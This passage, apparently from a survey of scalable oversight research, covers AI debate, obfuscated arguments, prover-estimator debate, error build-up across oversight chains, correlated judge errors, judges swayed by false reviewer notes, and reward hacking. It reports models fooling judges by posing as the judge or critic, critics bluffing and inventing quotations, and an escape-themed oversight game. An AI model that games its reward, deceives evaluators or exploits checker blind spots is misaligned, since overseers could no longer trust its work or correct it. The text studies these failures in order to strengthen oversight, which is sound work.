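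This works less well when the evidence is spread thinly. In another of Ought's cases, a false claim described a film's activists as high-school students, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The whole review made clear that they were immature adults, but the second expert could hardly show this in quotations of 200 characters. Longer extracts would probably have fixed this case, but they would help much less with a codebase or a research program, where the relevant context may be more than a person can read.

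## Debate between two models before a judge

In Ought's experiment, the opposing expert could only add quotations, but in debate the opponent can argue freely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to argue in front of a person, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training favors whatever wins the judge's decision.

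An assistant trained on people's approval may learn to mislead them, and an evaluator who needs its help will find it hard to notice. Debate addresses this weakness of the cycle by adding an equally capable second model that is rewarded for pointing out when the first is misleading.

### How a debate narrows a question

A debate goes like this:

1. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same.
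2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training makes each model more likely to answer and argue in ways that win.

Once training is over, the model can simply answer questions, without any debate.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a judge who asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska. Bob suggests Bali, and the judge leans toward it because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, the judge only has to check whether the trip is at least two weeks away.

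The debate doesn't list the beaches in Bali or the summer temperatures in Alaska. Each statement has to answer the one before it, and a model that changes its suggestion to Hawaii halfway through has conceded and should lose. All the possible arguments and counterarguments form an enormous tree, and the debate follows one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree only if both models argue as well as possible. If they do, Alice's loss means that her best line of argument failed, so her other lines would have failed too. Similarly, a weak Go player can't judge a professional's move, but can watch two professionals finish the game and count the score.

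### The PSPACE result

A debate can help a weak judge settle a question the judge couldn't answer alone, such as how many primes there are below one million. Suppose one model, Alice, claims there are 78,499, which is one more than the true number. Alice has to give a figure for each half of the range. The true figures are 41,538 below 500,000 and 36,960 above it, but Alice's have to add up to 78,499, so at least one of them is wrong. The other model, Bob, points to a half with a wrong figure, and Alice has to split that half in two and give new figures. They repeat this for about 20 rounds, or one more if the range is doubled, until they disagree about a single number and the judge checks whether it's prime.

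Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, given unlimited time. For any such problem, there is a judge that runs in polynomial time and a debate with polynomially many steps in which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all of NP and is probably much larger. It includes, for example, finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. As in recursive reward modeling, each further turn adds a quantifier to the question, and debate reaches PSPACE when the number of turns can grow with the size of the question.

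The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power, and that the judge never gets the final point wrong. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, since real models and people meet neither condition. In practice, debaters also need a way to show the judge evidence they can't fake.

Language models in 2018 couldn't debate, so the researchers tried a game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it recognized 59.4 percent of the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the judge sided with the honest player on 88.9 percent of the images. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer during the game.

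### Defending a lie and exposing one

Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that's true, telling the truth is the best strategy and the models should learn it in training; otherwise, training may produce two skilled liars. Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether the premise holds in a particular setting.

The argument for debate is that a lie has to fit all the surrounding facts, while an opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. In one example, the debaters can see a photo of a cat and the judge can't. Bob claims that the photo shows a dog. Alice points to a small area and says it's the cat's green eye, and Bob says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below that area. Bob then needs another lie to explain why there's no green there, and Alice can eventually show the judge a pixel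 that settles the dispute.

However, when one model exposes the other's false claim, the judge also has to understand and accept the correction. Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe what they want to hear. In the trust experiments by Jones and colleagues, students found truth and falsehood equally persuasive when they felt unsure. The assistants in those experiments had no opponent, so the result doesn't test debate's premise, but it suggests that the honest side can't count on sounding more convincing.

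Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that the researchers assign and the judge questions it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50 percent. This makes consultancy fairly easy to beat. A normal assistant is right more than half the time and isn't told to defend wrong answers.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

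The first clear success came from debates between people. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and a judge who couldn't see the story had to answer a question about it. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as the debater or consultant.

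In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used models for all the debating, on questions from the same set. Their main debater, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model chose the most persuasive. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts in both studies.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
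|---|---|---|---|
| People judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 84 | 74 | about 50 |
| GPT-4 judged by people (Michael and colleagues) | 78 | 80 | about 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by people (Khan and colleagues) | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo judged by a model (Khan and colleagues) | 76 | 54 | 48 |

GPT-4's debates did no better than its consultancies, partly because it was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 60 percent of the time. In about half of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. The most common problem in failed human debates was that the honest debater had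 overlooked good evidence, which better debaters should do less often.

Khan and colleagues found that the judge was right more often when debaters were made more persuasive, but less often when consultants were. This matters for training because a developer can reward persuasion without knowing the right answers. The contrast may exaggerate how bad consultancy is, though, because the model used as judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time, according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Training a model to win debates then raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, with no comparable gain in consultancy.

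Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results depended on hiding text from the judge. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and several models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then it didn't beat giving the judge the article. On the other sets, it helped weaker judges little or not at all.

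Debate is well suited to questions about a text that the debaters can read and the judge can't. The judge starts out knowing almost nothing about the text, so any true quotation helps, and a verified quotation can settle a dispute without the judge having to follow difficult reasoning. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. If the judge can see everything the debaters see, a debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, and a judge who can't solve a physics problem may also be unable to tell which of two arguments about it is right.

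Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, as a real assistant would. When a consultant argued for the answer it had chosen, the judge was just as convinced by wrong answers as by right ones, so training on the judge's verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When the model had an opponent, the judge accepted far fewer of its wrong answers and slightly fewer of its right ones.

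### People judging without a hidden text

Two newer studies had no text to show people and covered subjects that many of them were wrong about at first. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after an exchange with AI. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with consultancy fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent.

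In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. They recruited 507 people for several versions of the experiment and made sure that about half held a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who read a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent among people who questioned a consultant.

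Debate helped these people correct themselves, but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Its final score was only nine points above the consultancy group's and not far above guessing. Combining several people's judgments helped more. Carro and colleagues had small groups vote after reading a debate and gave confident members more weight. The groups were right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement.

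The results for model judges were mixed. After reading the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. So developers who want to save money by replacing human judges with models can't assume that what works for people will work for models.

### Debate as a source of training grades

For the proposed cycle, the most relevant question is whether a debate gives better grades than one model defending its own work. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with work that the judge could see in full:

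1. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem.
2. A second copy, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees.
3. Both make their case in two rounds of speeches.
4. A weaker model reads everything and judges whether the solution is correct.

The baseline was open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic and is a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to work out a rule from colored grids. A program can check the answers to both.

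The main measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself instead of just summarizing what the others said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
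|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first three gains are clear, although the first shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. The last two differences are consistent with no effect.

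Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. That would raise J, the strength of the training signal, by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input that broke the program or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant gave worse results than debate, so the benefit came from the independent check and not just from more computing power.

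Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps under two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge has to treat the critic's statements as claims to check. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had a critic to summarize. Because both conditions failed together, the study can't show whether either one would be enough. It does suggest that developers would benefit from testing for both before relying on a critic.

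The rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time when it saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement. So most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, much like those CriticGPT wrote. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and the researchers didn't train either model to win. The study is therefore good evidence for independent critics, but it barely tests the premise about lying.

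### Training a model on the judge's verdicts

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a comparison that most oversight experiments leave out. (RLAIF means reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained one copy of a model on a judge's ordinary grades and another on grades from debates. The model was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the task was competition mathematics. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

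In the debate version, the model sometimes played Alice, who solves the problem, and sometimes Bob, who criticizes the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

Without Bob, the model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up after it peaked.

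Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. It matters more that accuracy held up with debate, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when a model has peaked and stop training there.

In early runs, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which the judge favored, so the researchers had to limit him to 150 words. They think critics will learn to fool the judge unless something restricts them. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal mostly made up for the weaker judge, although she responded with capital letters and accusations.

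In another experiment, Bob was rewarded only when he convinced the judge of the truth. He improved very slowly, even though a separate test showed that the model could learn to recognize wrong solutions. This is a bad sign for the premise that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, at least with a judge this weak. Bob's bluffs sometimes worked, and the judge was often hard to convince of the truth.

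Still, this is the best evidence so far that debate improves training and not just individual verdicts. It comes from mathematics, where one wrong step can decide a debate, and no human acted as judge. The researchers said the next step is to test debate on tasks without checkable answers.

### Arguments too long for anyone to find the flaw

Debate can also fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, but the argument was so long that neither side could find the error. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

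They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that cryptographers constructed so that its factors would be extremely hard to find. A standard test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and gives two reasons: it has no prime factor below some large number X, and it has no smaller factor above X either. The honest debater knows that one of these must be false, but would have to find a factor to know which. If the debate splits each range again and again, any particular claim that the judge checks will almost certainly be true. (Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain why the standard test is much simpler to verify.)

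Suppose a judge must tell apart two arguments, one with 10,000 correct steps and another with 9,999 correct steps and one wrong one. A judge who checks 100 steps of the second argument at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the error. In both cases, one debater says that the argument is sound and the other says that there must be a mistake somewhere, so these claims don't help the judge tell the arguments apart.

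Dishonest debaters don't need to know where the mistake in their argument is. Barnes and Christiano describe a method in which the debater picks a claim that would support their answer and has about an even chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim by picking another of the same kind, and so on. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that they can support almost anything. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this method worked for every physics question they had studied.

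The problem makes the PSPACE result much less promising, because that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An unlimited Bob could always find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano write that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that is roughly NP with a checker that can use random numbers. They had found fixes for several other tricks. For example, a debater could question a saved copy of an evasive opponent that didn't know how the debate had continued, which made it harder for the opponent to change what an earlier statement meant. They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, and thought amplification had the same problem.

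Breaking an honest expert's argument into steps simple enough for a layperson may also make it so long that nobody can rule out an error in it.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in 2025. In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims that together support it.
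2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can check.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, they are all true with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, which isn't enough to support her conclusion. To beat Bob, Alice has to show that one of his estimates is wrong. Under a simplified scoring rule, she wins or loses the difference between Bob's estimate and the truth. If she picks a step at random and says that 99 percent is too low, she gains 1 point 99 times out of 100 and loses 99 points the other time. Her average gain is

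0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0

If she says that 99 percent is too high, her average profit is also zero. She can profit only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is. She built the argument without knowing where it is, so Bob doesn't need far more computing power than she has.

The same move can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose all 100 of her steps are true and Bob again gives each of them 99 percent. Her conclusion is certain, but multiplying his estimates gives it a probability of only 37 percent. Each estimate is just one point too low, and an error that small is very hard to prove. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, which is that small errors in the probabilities of the steps don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain that needs all 100 steps is not stable, but an argument that needs any 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence is, because its conclusion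 remains almost certain if each piece is 99 percent likely.

If the right answer has a stable argument, the protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. But many honest arguments are long chains. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in the individual steps for the honest side to win. They already thought debate could handle arguments that stay correct unless many steps fail, so the new protocol may be least helpful for the arguments most vulnerable to obfuscation.

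The guarantee also assumes that both debaters play close to their best. That assumption did not hold in 2026 when researchers used reinforcement learning to train language models to play the two roles.

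## Do mistakes grow or shrink from round to round?

The induction argument for the cycle fails if one assistant's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent. Leike and colleagues left open whether this happens.

### A simple model of the build-up

Suppose an agent's mistakes come from two sources. Some are new in each round of training, and others come from the assistant that helped people grade the agent. Then

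eₖ = b + m × eₖ₋₁

where eₖ is the error rate in round k, b is the new error per round, and m is the share of the assistant's error that passes to the next agent. This is only an illustration, and there seems to be no measurement of m for the full cycle. The table starts from a perfect assistant and sets b at 2 percent.

| Round | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 | m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
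| 3 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 13.0% | 51.9% |

If m is below 1, the error rate settles at b / (1 − m), which is 4 percent for m = 0.5 and 20 percent for m = 0.9. If m is above 1, the error rate keeps growing until the agent is useless.

The share m can be above 1 because one mistake by an assistant can affect many grades. The invented bug-finder, for example, never learned to spot functions that disagree about seconds and milliseconds. Suppose 2 percent of programs have this bug. Because the grades don't penalize it, training could raise the figure to 4 percent if careless code is a little easier to write. But m is below 1 if the evaluator notices some of the assistant's mistakes, or if the new agent learns the right behavior despite them.

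The error rate depends heavily on the length of the chain. Leike guessed that two or three steps of recursion might be enough, and after three rounds even m = 1.2 gives an error rate of only 7.3 percent. With a chain that short, a developer should probably worry about b as much as m.

The model also treats all mistakes as equal, although consistent grading errors do far more damage than random ones.

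### A loop that trains on its own combined answers

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, ran a loop much like amplification, with a fixed program in place of the person. In one task, a small model had to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. It first learned to cross single rooms. In each of the next 12 rounds, the program joined the model's routes through smaller grids into a route through a larger grid, and the model trained to give the whole route directly. The largest grids had 13 rooms.

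A model that started with 99.4 percent accuracy on single rooms ended with an average of 80.9 percent on grids of 2 to 13 rooms. One that started at 79.9 percent ended at 19.4 percent.

A rough calculation helps separate old errors from new ones. If each room's route fails independently, joining single-room routes would give the stronger model an average accuracy of about 96 percent on the larger grids and the weaker model about 25 percent. The weaker model therefore failed mostly because of the errors it started with, while the stronger model lost most of its accuracy to new errors during the rounds. The loop still extended what the models could do, whereas training on the model's direct answers to the larger grids gave little or no improvement.

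Combining the parts can also introduce errors. In a second task, the program split long sums into blocks and joined the results. For 1160 + 2245, the blocks are 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, which join to make 33105 instead of the correct 3405. Accuracy rose for a few rounds and then fell. When the researchers removed examples where a digit carried over from one block to the next, accuracy improved again. The model could even solve test sums with such carries, perhaps because it had learned carrying within blocks.

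Removing bad examples didn't help in a third task, finding the longest run of one repeated symbol in a string. The program joined two strings and kept the longer of their two runs, so it missed any longer run that crossed the join. Removing those cases left the model with none to learn from. Its accuracy was close to zero when the run across the join was three symbols longer than any run in either half. Overall accuracy stayed high, so it didn't reveal this failure.

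These models were tiny and no person graded anything, so the results are weak evidence about the cycle itself. But the experiment shows that the first assistant's accuracy can determine how far a chain gets.

Retraining code models on their own programs went worse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) reports that models from four families all fell below their starting scores over five rounds. Reviewing the programs before training, whether by the model itself or by something outside it, changed how far the scores fell but didn't prevent the decline. This setup is harsher than the cycle, in which a model learns from grades and doesn't simply copy earlier output.

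### Models that make the same mistakes

An assistant is least useful when it shares the blind spots of the agent it helps to grade. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. It counted only agreement beyond chance, because two models with 90 percent accuracy will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions even if their errors are independent. It also treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

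Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because better models resemble good judges, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

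The models are old and the evidence is correlational, but if the trend continues, m would rise as models improve.

Adding more judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted one error, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped lab test, in each of 416 records of AI agents working with patient data. Six AI judges read the faulty records and the correct versions. Ghafouri's score is equivalent to J, the share of faulty records a judge flags minus the share of correct records it flags. The best single judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because their errors largely overlapped.

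A simple program that checked the records against fixed rules added much more. It caught 71 percent of the errors and a majority vote of the judges caught 87 percent, but together they caught 97 percent. If the two failed independently, they would together catch about 96 percent (1 − 0.29 × 0.13). The judges caught every wrong medical code, while the program missed them all. The program caught 70 percent of misreported values, and the judges caught only 35 percent.

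The test can't show how many false alarms the program would add, because Ghafouri had used the program to select the correct records. But the test suggests that a second checker should work differently from the first. This also makes people useful, since their errors overlap less with an AI's than another AI's errors do.

### Judges that defer to an earlier verdict

Two judges with different blind spots can still make the same mistake if one sees the other's verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed its task. They first collected each judge's verdict, then added a one-sentence note claiming that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

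The false note reversed up to 40 percent of a judge's correct verdicts, and every judge reversed some on each of the five sets of tasks. In 67 to 75 percent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words, and then changed its verdict to match the note. These judges also gave in more often when they had investigated for longer, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the reversals.

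In a chain of assistants, a wrong verdict from an early round could spread this way and look like agreement among several independent judges. METR's investigators saw something similar when one analysis agent softened another's correct warning.

Warning the judge prevents some harmful reversals, but it also prevents some corrections. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent of correct verdicts. The share of wrong verdicts that correct notes fixed also fell, from 30 to 12 percent. A developer could instead hide earlier verdicts so that each judge decides alone, and send disagreements to a person. That would also lose some corrections, since about a third of them came from the judge investigating better after it read the note.

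### Training toward what the checker misses

The agent's training can also raise m, because it rewards anything the assisted evaluator wrongly approves. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed.

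A checker can also become less reliable because the model it checks has improved. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o mini check solutions to school mathematics problems without the answer key. It accepted 12 percent of the wrong solutions from the smallest model they tested and 55 percent of those from a model 28 times larger. The researchers attribute this to stronger models making subtler errors.

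On harder problems, two better checkers accepted 5 to 9 percent of wrong solutions, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o mini. One of them also rejected many correct solutions, turning down 46 percent of all solutions when only 39 percent were wrong.

Rajput and colleagues then tried a training loop. Whenever the checker rejected a solution, a stronger model wrote a new one, and the small model trained on these corrections. This made the small model worse. The true error rate of the solutions the system delivered ranged from 14 to 32 percent, but the checker's estimate stayed near 3 percent throughout. The result shows that a developer who measures progress with the same checker may not notice when errors grow. It isn't evidence that a checker's blind spots make errors grow, since this was a single training run and the small model may have gotten worse because it only practiced on the hardest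 problems.

To see what would happen if the loop worked, the researchers built a simulation in which the checker approved every answer in one region of the problems. The delivered error rate fell from 33 to 25 percent and then stopped falling, while a perfect checker brought it to zero. The imperfect checker never rejected wrong answers in that region, so they were never corrected. When the model also trained on answers the checker had accepted, the error rate fell only to 30 percent. So the overall error rate can fall while the remaining errors become concentrated where the checker misses them.

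### What corrects inherited mistakes

Sometimes the new agent corrects its teacher. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) suggests this may happen because, when most of the feedback is right, the intended behavior is a simpler explanation of it than the intended behavior plus the teacher's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already practiced the task. The small models were right 79.2 percent of the time on average, and the larger ones improved from 75.1 to 82.5 percent. The students therefore had an error rate of 17.5 percent, compared with their teachers' 20.8 percent. As a rough estimate, m was at most 0.84, and lower if training added new errors.

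That is encouraging, but these were ordinary language tasks on which the student was nearly as good as its teacher from the start, while in the cycle the work gets harder each round. Students also gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's, so the trend toward similar mistakes would weaken this kind of correction.

Tests against real outcomes are more dependable because they don't rely on an earlier model's judgment. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a small model proposed its own practice programs, and an interpreter ran them to get the right answers. Over three rounds, the model's score on a new exam rose from 8.3 to 16.7 percent. Training once on a similar amount of data gave 14.6 percent, so repeating the rounds may not have added much, but it did no damage. But few kinds of hard work have an interpreter to supply the answers, and real-world results may take years.

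People can find problems that the checker misses by grading a small random sample of answers themselves. If 14 percent of a model's answers are wrong, a sample of 100 will usually contain between 7 and 21 wrong ones, well above the 3 expected from a reported error rate of 3 percent. This works only if people can grade the sample correctly, which on hard work may take an expert many hours per answer.

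Random audits are much better at measuring errors than at removing them. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing a random 40 percent of all answers and adding the results to the training data lowered the final error rate only from 25 to 22 percent, because most audits went to answers that the checker already judged well. Using four checkers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14 percent. Real AI judges wouldn't do as well, since their blind spots overlap.

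Leike and colleagues also suggested using several agents and training some of them to look for and counteract mistakes. They recommended collecting feedback while the agent trains, so that people can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole. The debate experiment at Google DeepMind supports training a critic alongside the agent, as long as something keeps the critic from fooling the judge too.

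### When repeated checks help

Checking the same work several times should catch more mistakes, but only under certain conditions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work these out using interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Here a person questions a model about a claim, accepts the claim if it passes enough checks, and rejects it after one failure. Two numbers describe each check:

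- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes if the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person does wrong. It therefore passes one check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), and n checks with probability at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

A true claim passes all n checks with probability at least cⁿ if the model always answers adequately. The table shows these limits for q = 0.5 and c = 0.98.

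| Number of checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 82% |

Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. More checks also leave less time for each, which may lower c.

Several small checks can nevertheless be better than one thorough one. The researchers give the example of a person checking a model's multiplication of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Redoing the whole calculation would expose any error, but it is long, and the researchers assume the person gets it right 93.8 percent of the time. The person could therefore accept a wrong product up to 6.2 percent of the time. If the person instead runs five short random tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time, they accept a wrong product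 at most 3.3 percent of the time and a correct one at least 91.1 percent of the time. These results depend on assumed figures for human reliability, and if the full calculation were a bit easier for people, it would work well enough alone.

The more important condition is that q stays below 1 in every round, no matter what the model answers or what happened in earlier rounds. If the checker can't detect a particular flaw, q is 1 for that flaw, and the claim will pass no matter how many times it is checked. Asking the same AI judge ten times may correct its random mistakes but not its consistent ones.

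Choosing checks at random can provide a value of q that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organizer lists the 100 requirements the schedule must meet. If it fails one of them, a randomly chosen check has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the failure. The organizer can let the model's answers guide half of the checks and still rely on the random half, but q is then very close to 1. Even if every check is random, it takes about 300 of them to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5 percent, so going through the full list once would be quicker. Debate has the same difficulty with long arguments that contain one hidden error.

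Without a known q, the effect of repeated rounds is harder to predict. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) had one model criticize another's reasoning for up to four rounds. In 9 of 11 set-ups, accuracy fell from one round to the next at least once, in part because the critic sometimes objected to correct steps. Most set-ups still did better after four rounds than after one, and some of the drops may be noise.

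### Several small steps or one large one

A developer can choose how much more capable to make each new model than the one that helps oversee it. Smaller steps make each round easier but require more rounds. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated this trade-off with four games in which an overseer tries to stop or see through an opponent. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point advantage means ten wins for every loss. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed, with the best number of steps for each game, against a model rated 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

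| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

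Whether more steps help depends mainly on who would win if the overseer and its opponent were equally capable. Suppose the final model is 800 points above the first overseer. In a chain of n equal steps, each opponent is 800/n points above its overseer. If overseers have an advantage of A points in the game itself, and each added point of general ability helps both sides equally, every step succeeds with probability

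1 / (1 + 10^((800/n − A)/400))

and all n steps have to succeed.

| Steps | Overseer has a 600-point advantage | Neither side has an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

An overseer with an advantage wins the small steps easily, and about four steps is best. If the overseer has no advantage, it is more likely to lose than win at each step, so extra steps only add chances to lose. The case for a long chain therefore depends on checking being easier than doing the work, or at least easier than deceiving the checker.

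The advantage can change as models improve. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more. Two steps were best there over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

The success rates are not forecasts for real systems, because the games are simple and the opponents were models instructed to play a role. Engels and colleagues also acknowledge that their calculation treats the steps as independent, although errors in one step could make later ones worse or better. In their chain, a step either fails or produces a completely trustworthy overseer, so no mistakes pass from one round to the next.

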